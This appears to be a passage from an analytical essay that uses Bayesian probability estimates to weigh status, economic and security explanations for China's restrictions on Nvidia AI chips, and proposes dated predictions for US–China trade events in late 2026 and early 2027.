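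Taken literally, the calculation is wrong because it assumes that Beijing had exactly one motive. In its statement of 1 December, the ministry asked for relations based on "mutual respect" and, according to The Business Times, also said that American chip restrictions were meant to suppress China's AI development. Both complaints could be sincere. One solution is to add a fourth explanation, in which industrial policy set the limits and the insult affected their timing. It would predict the prompt notice as well as status does (0.6) and the H200 limits as well as economic interest does (0.7). If all four explanations start with a probability of one quarter, the mixed one ends at 47 per cent and economic interest at 23 per cent.

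That result is too favourable to the mixed explanation, because its likelihoods were the highest ones taken from each of the simpler explanations. A mixture of motives will nearly always fit past events better than a single motive. If the mixed explanation starts with a probability of 10 per cent instead, and the others with 30 per cent each, it ends at 23 per cent. It needs evidence that specifically supports a mixture, such as the Financial Times source's description of Lutnick's speech as "one more reason" for the policy.

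"Beijing" is also a misleading name for the decision-maker, because senior leaders, the internet regulator, the planning commission and Alibaba did not all want the same thing. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a person quoted by CNA. Companies were willing to pay that much for chips the state was keeping out. Officials' motives may also have differed. If regulators had already drafted the notice to help Huawei, and an offended leader told them to send it that week, both economic interest and grievance contributed to the state's action, even though each official had only one of those motives. The analyst should say whose decision each probability describes.

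Hindsight is the biggest source of error in these probabilities, because anyone choosing them today knows what Beijing did. An advocate of the status explanation can say that the H200's demeaning terms made limits likely. If Beijing had welcomed the chips, the same advocate could have said that politeness worked. Writing down the probabilities of both outcomes in advance prevents this, because they must add up to 1. Raising the chance of continued limits under the status explanation from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of an opening from 0.8 to 0.5, so the advocate could no longer have claimed an opening as strong support.

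### Reporting a mixed verdict

A single percentage for "status" hides the fact that different motives may have decided different things. It is better to divide the episode into separate decisions and give a verdict on each:

Beijing discouraged H20 purchases mainly to build up Chinese chipmakers, for income, independence or both. We are fairly confident of this because it was already discouraging purchases before the insult and kept limiting Nvidia's chips afterwards. Status grievance over the insult probably brought the notice forward or made it firmer, but we are less confident of this because sales had reopened only the day before the insult.

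The conclusion about timing is the weaker of the two and the more likely to change. A draft of the notice dated before 15 July 2025 would almost rule it out. Minutes showing that an official asked for the notice because of the interview would make it much stronger.

Each part of the verdict has its own remedy, assuming that Washington wants China to buy the chips.

| Verdict | Remedy | What would probably fail |
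|---|---|---|
| Status set the timing | Retract the remark, and keep officials from boasting when sales reopen | Offering more chips to make up for rudeness |
| Industry set the policy, for income | Offer something that benefits Chinese chipmakers, such as access to memory chips or equipment | An apology or a state dinner |
| Industry set the policy, for independence | Offer a supply that Washington can't cut off | A discount on Nvidia chips |

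Washington might reasonably refuse the last two remedies because they would strengthen a rival. Americans who never wanted to sell China the chips would think no remedy was needed.

The remedy for the most likely motive isn't always the one to try first, because some remedies have much larger downsides than others. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that retracting the remark has a downside of 1 for Washington and a benefit of 10 if status was the main motive. Retracting it is then worthwhile if the probability of status is above 10 per cent. Selling memory equipment has a downside of 20 and a benefit of 30 if the motive was economic, so it is worthwhile only if that probability is above 67 per cent. Washington should therefore retract the remark and not sell the equipment, whether the probability of status is 25 per cent or 45. The two analysts don't need to settle their argument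 about the H200, because it doesn't affect what Washington should do.

### Predictions for three dated events

Three events will soon provide evidence about why Beijing resists American controls. None had happened by 4 December 2026, so there is still time to record predictions.

The G20 summit meets near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump expects to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. Washington announced Xi's visit on 12 November, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it when Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* appeared later that month. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had cut the agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders. That honours China without giving it any chips. Xi's attendance would reveal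 little about his motives, though, because status, economic interest and security interest all give him reasons to go. A Chinese concession in return for the honour alone would be much more informative.

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Its last renewal does not show whether status or economic interest was the motive, because it came with both a public honour and a possible economic gain. Washington announced it as Trump gave Xi a rare airport welcome, according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). The two sides also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods, The Straits Times reported in *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). This time Washington plans a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and has warned that it could double the rate if talks collapse.

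China's suspension of its minerals ban ends on 27 January. Some Chinese controls will remain whether or not the ban returns. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, explained that exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military. A prediction that "the ban returns" should therefore mean only that the commerce ministry lets its ban on sales to the United States take effect again.

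The probabilities below are illustrative too. Each applies only if the condition in the first column holds.

| Condition | Record whether | Status | Economic | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami: Trump honours Xi, but Washington changes no tariff or chip rule | Beijing lengthens the minerals suspension or withdraws its threat of countermeasures by 31 December | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 January: Washington offers to renew the truce on the same tariffs and keeps its chip rule | Beijing refuses | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
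| 27 January: the truce has lapsed, but Trump and Xi remain friendly | Beijing keeps the minerals ban on hold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the motives start out equally likely, a refusal on 10 January would raise the probability of status grievance to 50 per cent and cut that of economic interest to about 13 per cent. A renewal would move them only to 27 and 41 per cent respectively, because every motive makes renewal fairly likely. Beijing may want to keep Trump's goodwill as protection against harsher American policies, which is why the figures for the material motives in the last row are not lower.

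The two January outcomes may come from a single decision. If the governments renew the truce and Beijing then extends the suspension to match, the second announcement adds almost no evidence beyond the first. If Washington softens its remote-access rule before the 27th, the minerals decision will no longer be a test of respect alone.

If, as the mixed verdict on the H20 suggests, material interests set Chinese policy and status mostly affects its timing, Beijing will make no lasting concession on minerals in return for ceremony, and the suspension will keep following the truce. Insults and honours might move an announcement by days or weeks. A long extension after the truce had lapsed, with no tariff relief or prospect of easier chip rules, would count against that verdict.

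The H200s in Hong Kong allow one more prediction. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China, so new deliveries are no longer a useful measure, but Beijing can still admit the existing stock. Approvals reported in July were likely to total fewer than 200,000 chips. If Beijing lets in more than that by 27 January, while the American business warning it called a smear still stands, a shortage will be a better explanation than pride. The forecast also has to include, from the start, a figure for how many AI chips Chinese manufacturers can supply. Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Without that figure, supporters of the economic explanation could claim success whether the chips were admitted or stayed in Hong Kong.
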